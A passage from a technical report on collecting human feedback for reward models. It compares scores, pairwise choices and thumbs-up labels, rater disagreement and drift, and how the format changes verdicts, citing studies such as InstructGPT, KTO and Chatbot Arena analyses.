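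A regression model also gives scores on a scale that people can interpret. Wang and colleagues trained one on scores from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and its predictions usually stayed in that range. On a public test, the scores from their best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. A developer who wants to keep only good responses as training examples can set a minimum score with the regression model, but with a Bradley–Terry model can only pick the best responses to each prompt.

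Regression treats every step on the scale as equally large. Suppose two raters both give A a 5, while one gives B a 7 and the other gives it a 4. B has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. But suppose 5 is the lowest score for a message the tenant could send, so the step from 4 to 5 is worth three times as much as each step above it. If 4 is worth 4 points, then 5 is worth 7 and 7 is worth 9. The same ratings now put A ahead, 7 to 6.5.

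An ordinal model doesn't need equal steps between scores. It works like the threshold model for strength labels, except that the thresholds divide the rater's impression of one response, not of the gap between two. Training fits a seven-point scale's six thresholds along with the reward. The next table shows an invented case with generous raters, who give a 7 to any impression above 0.5. The lower thresholds are at 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4, and the noise is logistic, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

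| Response | Underlying score | Share of raters who give 7 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 83% | 6.7 |
| B | 1.4 | 71% | 6.4 |
| C | −0.6 | 25% | 4.9 |
| D | −3.0 | 3% | 2.7 |

Most raters give both A and B the top score, so the averages hide much of the difference between them. The gap between A and B is about 30% of the gap between C and D in the underlying scores, but only about an eighth in the averages. Regression would learn the averages, whereas an ordinal model with enough data would recover the underlying scores, provided all raters share the same thresholds. The ordinal model leaves only one constant undetermined for the whole dataset, while comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave one per prompt.

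A developer can also turn scores into pairs, with the higher-scoring response as the winner, and train on the Bradley–Terry loss. The boiler scores of 7, 5, 2 and 1 give the same six pairs as the ranking did. These pairs don't show that C and D scored low, how large each gap was, or how responses to different prompts compare. The conversion also drops pairs with equal scores, although in Nvidia's data the raters' combined verdict favoured one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score.

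In early experiments, Wang and colleagues got comparatively poor Bradley–Terry models from pairs made this way. They suggest that people who score responses one at a time aren't looking for the small differences that decide a comparison.

The absolute quality of the responses in a pair also matters for training. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, grouped pairs by the winner's score and kept the gaps between winner and loser similar. Pairs such as 9 against 7 trained better assistants than pairs such as 3 against 1, by 9.35 points across its benchmarks. The study used direct preference optimisation, and a pair like C over D gives that method a poor example to move towards. Without the scores, the developer can't filter out such pairs.

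### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a chat product is a two-point scale, the shortest possible. It collects one label for one response, often from the person who wrote the prompt. The tenant can tell whether C was useful without seeing a second response.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train an assistant directly on such labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The method first measures how much more likely the assistant is to write a response than the model it started from:

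r = log(probability under the assistant / probability under the starting model).

It compares r with a reference point z, which estimates how far the assistant has drifted from the starting model overall. The value of an example is then

- λ(up) × σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs up,
- λ(down) × σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs down,

and training tries to raise the total value. The two λ weights set how much approvals and rejections count, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Making an approved response more likely raises its r, but if the assistant drifts in general to achieve this, z rises too and the gain disappears. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the assistant therefore has to learn what made the response good.

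The value curve is flat at both ends, so an approved response has little effect on training if the assistant is already very likely, or very unlikely, to write it. This protects against mistaken clicks, but it can also make the method skip correct labels that are hard to learn from.

In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues labeled the winner of each pair desirable and the loser undesirable. They call this assumption naive. For example, choosing C over D for the boiler prompt would label C desirable, and the assistant would learn to send tenants an essay on boiler pressure.

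Even so, the method did as well as or better than direct preference optimisation on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers kept only one response per prompt, which removed the pairs and cut the training data by 72%. When a language model compared the assistants' responses with reference answers, the assistant trained on single labels won 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the one trained with direct preference optimisation on all the pairs. Each figure has a 90% interval of almost 4 points either way, so the two methods performed similarly even though one had much less data.

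Real users may press one button far more often than the other. To imitate this, the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples and gave the rest about 13 times the weight. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the method still beat direct preference optimisation on the full data. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same approach to models that write by refining a whole passage in steps. These results show that single labels can train an assistant well, but none of the tests described here used ratings from real users, who may respond only when they are delighted or annoyed.

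A developer can convert scores into desirable and undesirable labels by choosing a cut-off. With a cut-off of 4, A and B become desirable and C and D undesirable. With a cut-off of 6, B also becomes undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to scores far from the cut-off.

### Two raters, two scales

Scores have a weakness that comparisons largely avoid. A generous rater and a strict rater can give the four boiler responses different scores even if they agree completely on the order of the responses and how far apart they are.

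| Response | Generous rater | Strict rater | Generous, minus own average | Strict, minus own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| B | 6 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 4 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

If the strict rater scores A, the message to the landlord, and the generous rater scores C, the explanation of boiler pressure, A gets a 4 and C gets a 5. A regression model trained on these scores would learn that C serves the tenant better. A comparison can't produce this error, because the same person judges both responses.

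Per-rater normalisation subtracts each rater's average from their scores, which removes the false difference in the table. If one rater uses a wider range than another, the developer can also divide each rater's scores by their spread.

This correction assumes that the raters saw equally good responses on average. Suppose the generous rater scored only A and B, and the strict rater only C and D. After normalisation, A and C get +0.5, and B and D get −0.5. The developer can no longer tell from the scores that C and D failed, although detecting such failures was the reason for collecting scores. To avoid this, the developer has to assign responses to raters at random and have each rater score enough of them.

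Anchor examples give raters a reference point other than their own average. For an evaluation of toxic text, Ouyang and colleagues had raters score how plausibly a response continued a sentence, and described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant. A 4 meant a somewhat plausible continuation with an error that would be a little surprising. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward model quality, gave its three raters the same criteria and training, and had them review all their scores at the end to keep their standards consistent.

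The developer can also have every rater score a few of the same responses. If the generous rater gives B a 6 and the strict rater gives it a 3, the developer can estimate that their scales differ by 3 points. Scores are noisy, so a reliable estimate takes more than one shared response.

Anchors don't help much when most scores pile up at one end. OpenAI even told raters, in its instructions for the plausibility scale, that they could use 7 "pretty liberally". In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge questions that reviewers or language models had written about scientific papers. In a pilot with scores from 1 to 5, over 85% of the ratings were at the extremes, and the researchers switched to yes-or-no labels to reduce ambiguity. A five-point score can hold up to 2.3 bits, but at most 1.7 when 85% of ratings fall on two points. A yes-or-no label can hold up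 to 1 bit. Raters were judging specific qualities, such as whether a question used evidence from the paper, so scores for overall quality may spread out more.

### Standards that rise over time

Raters' standards can also change from month to month. Chen and colleagues measured this with votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website. Voters didn't know which chatbots they were judging.

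For the same pair of chatbots, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024, which accounts for most of the votes, the stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes showed no trend, so people still preferred the same chatbots even as they more often found neither response acceptable.

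The rise was nearly as large after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, so harder prompts probably explain little of it. It was 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts. Voters who stayed for over a month became harsher, and newcomers were harsher on their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. The evidence on individuals is less certain, because the researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

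Chen and colleagues conclude that people judge a chatbot against what they expect from chatbots. The average chatbot on the site in August 2024 would have beaten the average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

This is a problem for a developer who combines flags from several years, because a response that passed in 2023 may fail in 2024. The change may come from users expecting more, not from voters making mistakes. If so, the newer flags describe what satisfies users today, and the older ones are out of date in a way that older choices between two responses mostly aren't.

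Drift can be corrected much as shared examples correct for differences between two raters. For each chatbot, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from the chatbot's own results, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could make a similar correction by having raters score a fixed set of old responses every month. Arena's voters are volunteers with no written guidelines, so paid raters with anchored scales may drift less.

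### Checking comparisons against scores

Since a Bradley–Terry score is only defined within one prompt, a high score need not mean a good response. Touvron and colleagues at Meta tested whether it does for Llama 2 by asking three raters to score responses to a set of test prompts from 1 to 7 and comparing these ratings with the reward models' scores. The two matched well overall, and the researchers concluded that they could use the reward as a measure of a single response, even though the models had learned only from pairwise choices.

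The Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee this result. One likely reason for it is that a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If the model has learned that responses which ignore the question lose, it will tend to give them low scores even on prompts where every response ignores the question. But the check compares averages, so it could miss prompts on which all the scores are too high or too low.

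An average of three raters' scores is also an imprecise standard. If the scores for one response have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, an average of three has a standard error of 0.7 points, and an average of 25 has a standard error of 0.24. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' open-ended responses are, collected 25 human ratings per example for its own check of reward models.

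Meta also relied on the absolute level of a reward in training. The assistant's reward normally came from the helpfulness model, but if the safety model scored a response below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the safety score was used instead. On Meta's test data, 89% of the responses below this cut-off were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it. A higher cut-off would include more unsafe responses and also more safe ones, so these figures partly depend on where Meta set it.

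The closest comparison between training on scores and training on pairwise choices comes from Nvidia's data, where raters both scored and compared the same responses. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

| What the reward model learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, by regression | 93.0% |
| Choices, plain Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Choices, weighted by preference strength | 92.7% |
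| Scores first, then weighted choices | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the labels. The results support this for scores and weighted choices, because the 0.3-point gap between them is smaller than the standard error of about half a point. Combining the two scored highest, but only 0.7 points above scores alone. Further training the regression model on unweighted choices slightly lowered its accuracy.

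RewardBench checks only which of two responses a reward model scores higher, so a model that gave both C and D excellent scores would still be marked correct as long as C scored higher.

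## How noisy is each format?

A verdict is noisy to the extent that the same rater might give a different one when judging the same responses again. Researchers seldom ask the same person to judge twice. They usually give one item to two people and count how often the verdicts match, but two people can also disagree for reasons that would persist if they judged again.

### Why two raters disagree

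| Source of disagreement | Example | Would the rater repeat the verdict? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater clicks the wrong button or overlooks a false statement | Often not | More verdicts on the same item |
| Hard pair | Two messages to the landlord differ by a comma | About half the time | Choosing pairs that differ more |
| Unclear guidelines | Nobody has said whether one false detail outweighs a better message | Yes, if the rater has settled on a personal rule | Clearer guidelines |
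| Different readings of the prompt | One rater thinks the user wants a finished speech, another an outline | Usually | Asking the user |
| Different values | One rater likes brief messages, another thorough ones | Usually | Little, though the developer can record who judged |

Raters' slips and hard-to-judge pairs produce random noise, which averaging over more raters can reduce. Disagreements that come from interpreting the request differently or holding different values are stable, so averaging only shows which view is more common. Unclear guidelines can cause both kinds of disagreement, because raters without a rule may make up a new one each time or settle on their own.

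For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from the project that preceded InstructGPT, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, the writer of the post is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary covers most of her worries but wrongly says that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. The guidelines ranked the qualities of a good summary but gave no firm rule for trading one off against another. A clearer rule would probably have settled the disagreement, but seven more raters might well have split again.

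Researchers on the same project who compared summaries separately agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion could therefore resolve much of their disagreement, such as disagreement over a missed detail or an unsettled rule, although one researcher may sometimes have given way to another.

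Raters also agree less often when the source material is unclear. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters compared summaries that a model had written from its own summaries of shorter passages. They agreed less often when they found those shorter summaries incoherent.

Dropping the pairs that raters found close, as Nvidia did, raises the agreement rate without improving the raters' judgment. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that maximising agreement may leave comparisons a model can learn only superficial things from.

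### The reported rates

Developers reported most of the well-known agreement rates between 2019 and 2023. In the earliest of these projects, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters chose among several responses, and the researchers compared those choices with their own. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had four people judge 500 pairs of responses to instructions for an AI assistant, with "equal" as a third answer, and compared the fourth person's verdict with the majority of the other three.

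| Project | Who was compared with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | A researcher and a rater | 38% ± 5 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries from one small model | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| The same summaries | Raters with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, all training data | Raters with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Raters who supplied the training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
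| InstructGPT | Held-out raters, who supplied none, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Anthropic | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
| Bansal and colleagues | One rater with the majority of three others | 62.7% |

InstructGPT's raters ranked responses and Anthropic's raters chose between two, but the projects also differed in their raters, their pairs and how they treated ties. The table therefore can't show that rankings are more reliable than pairwise choices.

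OpenAI gave a screening test to InstructGPT's training raters but not to the held-out raters, who still agreed with each other more often. Stiennon and colleagues kept only raters who met a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers, which partly explains the 77% agreement rate. Anthropic did not select its crowdworkers for agreement.

The difficulty of the pairs matters at least as much. In the summarisation project, researchers' agreement differed by 15 points between the easiest and hardest pairs, about as much as the gap between Anthropic's 63% and InstructGPT's 77.3%. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 pairs, and its researchers suspected the sample was unrepresentative because their reward models were several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

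The projects also counted ties differently. Stiennon and colleagues excluded any pair on which either person was indifferent. Bansal and colleagues kept such pairs and gave half a point when only one side said "equal". In their human comparisons, people answered "equal" about 31% of the time. If the majority verdicts had the same share of ties, someone who answered "equal" to every pair without reading it would score about 65% under this scoring (0.31 + 0.69 / 2), slightly more than the real raters did.

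How often people agree by chance depends on the number of possible answers. Two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two responses and a quarter of the time when there are four. The 38% agreement in the first row is therefore better than it looks, though still low.

### From agreement to error

Suppose two raters judge a pair independently and each picks the better response with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

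a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. The next table shows p for several agreement rates, along with the chance that a majority of three such raters would pick the better response.

| Agreement rate | Chance that one rater is right | Chance that a majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (Anthropic) | 75% | 85% |
| 65% (hardest summaries) | 77% | 87% |
| 72.6% (InstructGPT, training raters) | 84% | 93% |
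| 77.3% (InstructGPT, held-out raters) | 87% | 95% |
| 80% (easiest summaries) | 89% | 96% |

On these assumptions, people chose the worse response in one in six of InstructGPT's training comparisons and one in four of Anthropic's. The formula also assumes that the two people are equally accurate. Anthropic compared researchers with crowdworkers, and if the researchers were right 84% of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right only 69% of the time.

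The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone gets the easy pairs right and guesses at random on the rest. If 45% of pairs are easy, raters would agree on 45% + 55% / 2, or about 73%, which matches InstructGPT's rate. But the average rater would then be right only about 73% of the time, instead of 84%. Any accuracy between 73% and 84% is compatible with the observed agreement.

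Raters can agree and still misjudge the user's intent, because their errors may not be independent. If every rater favours long responses, they will all choose the page-long message B over the short message A, and the agreement rate will be perfect even though the tenant wanted A.

The formula also assumes that one response is better for everyone, so a rater with a minority view counts as wrong even if the user shares that view.

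Data from the summarisation project allow a partial check. Raters there agreed with each other, and with researchers, 72% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and errors were independent, a majority of three raters should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. If all the disagreement came from pairs where raters were equally likely to choose either summary, a majority would still agree with a researcher only 72% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found 77%, close to the first figure. Taking a majority therefore removed much of the disagreement, but this doesn't prove that the disagreement was noise. The effect would be the same if 83% of people always preferred one kind of summary and 17% always preferred another, because three raters would usually include at least two from the larger group.

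In a related check for InstructGPT, OpenAI split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on the judgments of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of judgments by raters in their training data and 69.6% of judgments by the remaining group. The small drop suggests that the models learned little that was specific to individual raters. The raters could still have differed in their values, since each group could contain the same mix.

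### Scores and choices on the same items

A fair comparison of formats needs the same people to judge the same items in both formats. The most thorough one in this report, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used 150 Chinese paintings rather than dialogue. The paintings were divided into three categories, each with its own panel of five specialists. The specialists scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of paintings per category on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

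| Measure | Choices | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five experts' rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 means identical) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation of an expert's ranking with the panel's, lowest to highest | 0.78–0.92 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Pairs on which all five experts gave the same verdict | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Agreement on pairs beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Total expert time | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

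For the two rows about pairs, the researchers counted the painting with the higher score as the preferred one. Pairwise choices showed higher agreement than scores on every measure, with the largest advantage for overall quality and artistic conception, the least concrete of the five qualities.

Differences in how experts used the scale probably explain part of this. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of paintings given a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. These differences persisted even though every expert had seen reference paintings for each score and could look at them again throughout.

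The comparison still favours pairwise choices in two ways. The experts scored every painting before they began comparing them, so they had already seen the paintings when they made their choices. They also spent 15 times as long on choices as on scores. Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's pairs, whereas the expert scored it once on each quality. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remains in further analyses that match the two formats by number of verdicts and number of experts, but those analyses don't match them by hours spent.

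The data don't show that an hour spent on choices gives a more reliable ranking than an hour spent on scores. One expert's choices gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's after about 7 hours of work. Three experts' averaged scores reached 0.910 after about an hour and a half in total. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers checked each format against its own panel's ranking. The experts may also have compared more pairs than they needed to, since in a pilot that used a language model's choices, the ranking hardly changed after far fewer than 612 pairs.

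In the same study, experts saw some pairs twice and repeated their own verdict on 78% to 93% of them. Five experts who held the same views and were only as inconsistent as the lowest rate implies would all agree on about half the pairs. The five experts in the study all agreed on 42.4%, so some of their disagreement probably came from real differences of opinion about the paintings rather than noise. Repeats came after as few as ten other pairs, so experts may have remembered their first answers and seemed more consistent than they were.

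In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for AI-generated videos. Five people judged whether single videos met specific criteria, such as physically plausible motion, and also compared pairs of videos. They agreed on 77.3% of the pass/fail judgments and 54.7% of the comparisons.

The raw gap exaggerates the difference. The reported kappas, 0.49 for pass/fail and 0.35 for comparisons, imply chance agreement of about 55% and 30%, respectively. Chance agreement can't fall below 50% with two options, so the comparison must have offered more than two. Agreement was still higher for pass/fail after correcting for chance, probably because the question was easier. If two videos both show a person with three arms, everyone can fail both, but deciding which is worse is harder. Lian and colleagues were also testing their own method, which relies on pass/fail labels.

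Other comparisons outside dialogue mostly favour judging items side by side. Best–worst scaling gave more repeatable results than nine-point ratings for single words and short phrases. Zhao and colleagues cite a machine translation study in which people who saw two translations together agreed with each other more than people who marked the errors in one. However, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* reports that a reward model trained to predict 1-to-7 scores for book summaries was about as accurate as models trained on choices. Scores much noisier than the choices would probably have produced a less accurate model.

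There is less evidence for responses from an assistant. Besides the 500 pairs, Bansal and colleagues collected scores from four people for 1,000 responses. The fourth person's score differed from the average of the other three by 1.08 points on the 1-to-7 scale. That figure can't be compared directly with the 62.7% agreement on choices, because it is a difference in points, while the agreement figure is a percentage of verdicts.

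### When comparing should beat scoring

The gap of 1.08 points implies that different people's scores for one response have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, if we ignore rounding and the ends of the scale. If one response is truly a point better than another and a different rater scores each, the better response gets the higher score only about 73% of the time.

Part of the spread in scores comes from some raters being more generous than others, and the rest is each rater's own random error. A pairwise choice corrects for differences in generosity, but it also discards the size of the difference between the two responses' scores. When the responses are nearly equal and the errors are normally distributed, the choice keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in that difference.

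Pairwise choices carry more information than scores from different raters only when differences in raters' generosity account for more than about 36% of the variance in scores. This threshold assumes that raters make errors of the same size in both formats. It applies only to pairs of similar quality, because a choice between clearly unequal responses gives little information about how far apart they are.

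If one rater scores both responses, the rater's generosity cancels out when the scores are compared, as it does in a pairwise choice. A choice is then more informative than the scores only if seeing the responses side by side makes the rater's judgment more precise. That seems plausible for two drafts of the same message, because a date missing from one is easy to notice when the other includes it. It seems less plausible for two long answers that take different approaches, because the rater must remember one while reading the other.

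Pairwise choices also make it easier to check the raters. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10, which can hold more information per label, but dropped them because they struggled to judge how well a rater was doing. If a researcher gives a response a 7 and the rater gives it a 6, the rater may have made a mistake or may be a little stricter.

### Order and fatigue

In a pairwise choice, one response has to come first or appear on the left. In the painting study, individual experts picked painting A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time, even though they could also call a tie. If the researchers assigned the positions at random, every expert leaned towards the first painting, some of them strongly. But the figures may not reflect any bias if better paintings tended to appear first.

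A bias toward the first response does little harm if the developer randomises the order. Suppose raters pick the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, and without this bias would prefer the short message A to the long message B 67% of the time. A then wins 75% of the time when it comes first and 57% when it comes second, which averages to 66%. But if the interface always shows the newest model's response first, and that model wrote A, it appears to win 75% of the time, and collecting more verdicts won't correct the error.

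A developer can check whether order affects a language model's judgments by showing it each pair of responses in both orders. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model they used as a judge, and recorded "equal" when the verdict flipped. A person who sees the same pair again a moment later will probably remember their first answer, so testing people requires a long gap between the two orders or different raters for each.

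What raters read first also matters. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post. A vague summary can seem clear to someone who already knows the story, and this step brought out ambiguities that raters might otherwise have missed.

Fatigue should affect formats that demand more reading or more decisions. The painting experts spent about seven hours each on choices and less than half an hour on scores, yet their choices agreed more, so fatigue didn't cancel the advantage of comparing. We can't infer much from that about raters who read page-long responses all day. To check for changes over a longer period, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare summaries written by people with those of one early model throughout the project, and the raters' preference stayed about the same.

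### Time per judgment

Judging a pair can take less than twice as long as judging a single item. Based on total hours, experts in the painting study spent about 42 seconds on each pair and 34 seconds on each single painting, judging all five qualities each time. The pairwise choices took much longer overall because each expert judged 612 pairs but only 50 single paintings.

With text, reading takes up much of the time. For the shortest passages in the book project, raters needed about 2.5 minutes to read the passage and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, or 4 minutes per comparison. The researchers therefore usually asked each rater for all three comparisons among three summaries of one passage. Reading the passage once for three comparisons should have cut the time to 2.3 minutes per comparison, but it took only 1.8 minutes, possibly because each summary appeared in two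 of the comparisons.

At that rate, three comparisons take about 5.4 minutes and give at most 2.58 bits of information, since three summaries have six possible orders. One pair takes 4 minutes and gives at most one bit. Comparing three summaries provides up to 0.48 bits per minute, nearly twice the 0.25 from a single pair. The gain is smaller when the prompt is short, like the request about the boiler, because a rater can read it in seconds and spends nearly all the time on the responses.

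### More raters or more items?

Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three raters matched the researchers more often than a single rater's verdict did, but they usually collected only one verdict per pair so that they could cover more pairs. A calculation supports covering more pairs. At 84% accuracy, a choice gives 0.37 bits, so three raters judging three different pairs give 1.10 bits in total, compared with 0.64 bits if all three judge the same pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict. The reading time is the same either way, because each rater reads a prompt and two responses.

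Training a reward model also averages out some of the noise, as adding raters would. The model learns from many similar pairs, so right verdicts on some can outweigh a wrong verdict on another. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers who supplied its training data did.

For the same reason, throwing out unreliable verdicts can do more harm than good. In the summarisation project, verdicts that raters were less confident about were less useful for training, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't help either.

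Paying several raters to judge each pair is worthwhile when the developer wants to measure how much raters disagree. Stiennon and colleagues did this for only part of their data, drawing 10% to 20% of each rater's comparisons from a shared pool, which let them measure agreement and show raters where they had disagreed.

Test sets also need less noisy verdicts than training data. If one rater in six picks the worse response, a reward model that always prefers the better one will score only 83% against single verdicts, but 93% against the majority vote of three raters. An accuracy of 72% may therefore be closer to the best score the test allows than to 100%.

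Adding raters improves scores more than choices. In the painting study, going from one expert to three raised the correlation with the panel's ranking from 0.791 to 0.910 for scores and from 0.860 to 0.947 for choices. Raters differ in how generous they are, so a second rater partly offsets the first rater's bias, which more scores from the first rater would not do.

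## Does the verdict change when the format changes?

Raters can largely agree with one another within each format and still favour a different response when the format changes. Suppose most raters give the long message B a higher score than the short message A when they judge them separately, but pick A when they see the two together. An assistant trained on these judgments would learn to write long or short messages depending on which format the developer used.

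In a 2023 study, Bansal and colleagues measured how often the verdict changes with the format. Alpaca-7B, a small language model trained to follow instructions, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. For 500 pairs of responses, four crowdworkers scored each response alone from 1 to 7, and four others picked the better of the two or answered "equal". Nobody did both tasks. The researchers combined three people's verdicts in each format, treated the response with the higher score as the winner, and checked whether the two formats gave the same result. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did both tasks, on 42,000 pairs.

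The formats gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the human comparisons and 58.0% of those by GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures, but its detailed results give them this way round.)

### What the 59% consists of

A different verdict can mean that the two formats produced opposite winners, or that one produced a winner and the other a tie. The rows marked "if unrelated" show the results expected if each format kept its own share of wins and ties, but the score verdict on a pair did not help predict the choice.

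| Judge | Same verdict | A tie in one format only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| People, if unrelated | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42% | 49% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, if unrelated | 38% | 50% | 11% |

In about three-quarters of the human disagreements, only one format produced a tie. Scores produced more ties than choices did, 41% against 31%, partly because about 80% of the responses scored above 4, which left most pairs with only 5, 6 and 7 as possible scores. Averaging can also hide a difference. If three raters give one response 5, 6 and 6 and another 6, 6 and 7, the averages are 5.7 and 6.3, and both round to 6. The researchers rounded this way when they measured agreement between raters, and probably did so here too. For choices, the interface told people to use "equal" sparingly.

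GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt didn't offer "equal" as an answer, so the researchers counted a pairwise choice as a tie when the model's pick changed after they reversed the order of the responses. This happened on 47% of pairs.

The two formats produced opposite winners in 14% of the human comparisons, which would give a reward model contradictory training data. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winner was the same 66% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

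That is a weak match, but people using the same format didn't match well either. One person's choice agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, the agreement between formats is 40.6 + 45.0 / 2, or about 63%. If the formats were interchangeable, we would expect a somewhat higher figure, because this comparison has three people on each side and so less noise. The format may therefore have some effect of its own, but most of the 59% could come from ties and ordinary disagreement between raters.

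The pairs where the formats picked opposite winners were also closer in quality. Their scores differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 points where the formats agreed. The people choosing between responses agreed less with one another on the pairs with opposite winners. If many reversals come from near-random choices, they should occur mostly on close pairs.

The rate for GPT-4 was 50%, with a standard error of about 4 points. GPT-4 is a stronger model and so probably a less erratic judge, which would also explain the drop.

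### The same people in both formats

Bansal and colleagues had different people score and choose, so they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the rater. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people do both. They took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set. Two graduate students judged each pair. They scored each response alone from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, picked the better response in each pair or neither. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

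| Who was compared with whom | Same verdict | A tie on one side only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's scores with the same person's choices | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two people, both choosing | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Two people, both scoring | 54% | 32% | 14% |

Changing the format affected verdicts no more than changing the judge did. When a student judged the same pair in a different format, they contradicted their own earlier verdict outright on 12% of pairs. Two students who both used pairwise choice contradicted each other on 19%.

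Dsouza and Kovatchev read their results differently, arguing that the formats may measure different things because agreement is weaker across formats than within one. That gap appears only after they drop the pairs on which the two raters differed most. Dropping them raises agreement within a format to 62% for scores and 67% for choices, while agreement across formats stays at 62%. But the filter removes disagreements between raters by design, so it was bound to raise agreement within a format.

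The study had no group of students who answered the same question twice in the same format. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated their own preference after three days only 68% of the time, so the students' 60% consistency across two formats might be close to what it would have been within one format.

A second result is weak evidence for the researchers' reading that the format determines which prompts are hard. They called an item ambiguous when its two raters were at least three steps apart, which happened for about 10% of the scores and 13% of the choices. The two sets of ambiguous items overlapped by only 0.25, where 1 would mean that they were identical. Unrelated sets of this size would overlap by somewhat more than 0.1, so some items were hard in both formats. With only two raters per item, a large disagreement is often due to chance and unlikely to recur in the other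 format, so the overlap could be low even if the same prompts were hard in both. Pooling the two kinds of label didn't help, since overall agreement was almost the same as with the choices alone.

### Seeing both responses, or choosing between them?

In a pairwise choice, the rater sees both responses and chooses between them instead of scoring one alone. To isolate the effect of seeing both, Bansal and colleagues' study included a third condition in which raters saw both responses but gave each a score from 1 to 7. The researchers turned these scores into verdicts and compared those verdicts with the ones from single scores.

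The two sets of scores disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, almost exactly as often as single scores disagreed with choices. The question was the same in both conditions, so choosing can't have caused the disagreement. The researchers suggest that people focus on different qualities when they can see a second response.

But noisy scores would produce the same result. The study didn't include a second group scoring the responses one at a time, and that group might also have disagreed with the first on more than half the pairs. The researchers also didn't report how often side-by-side scores matched the choices. If seeing both responses is what matters, those scores should match the choices clearly more often than the single scores did (41%).

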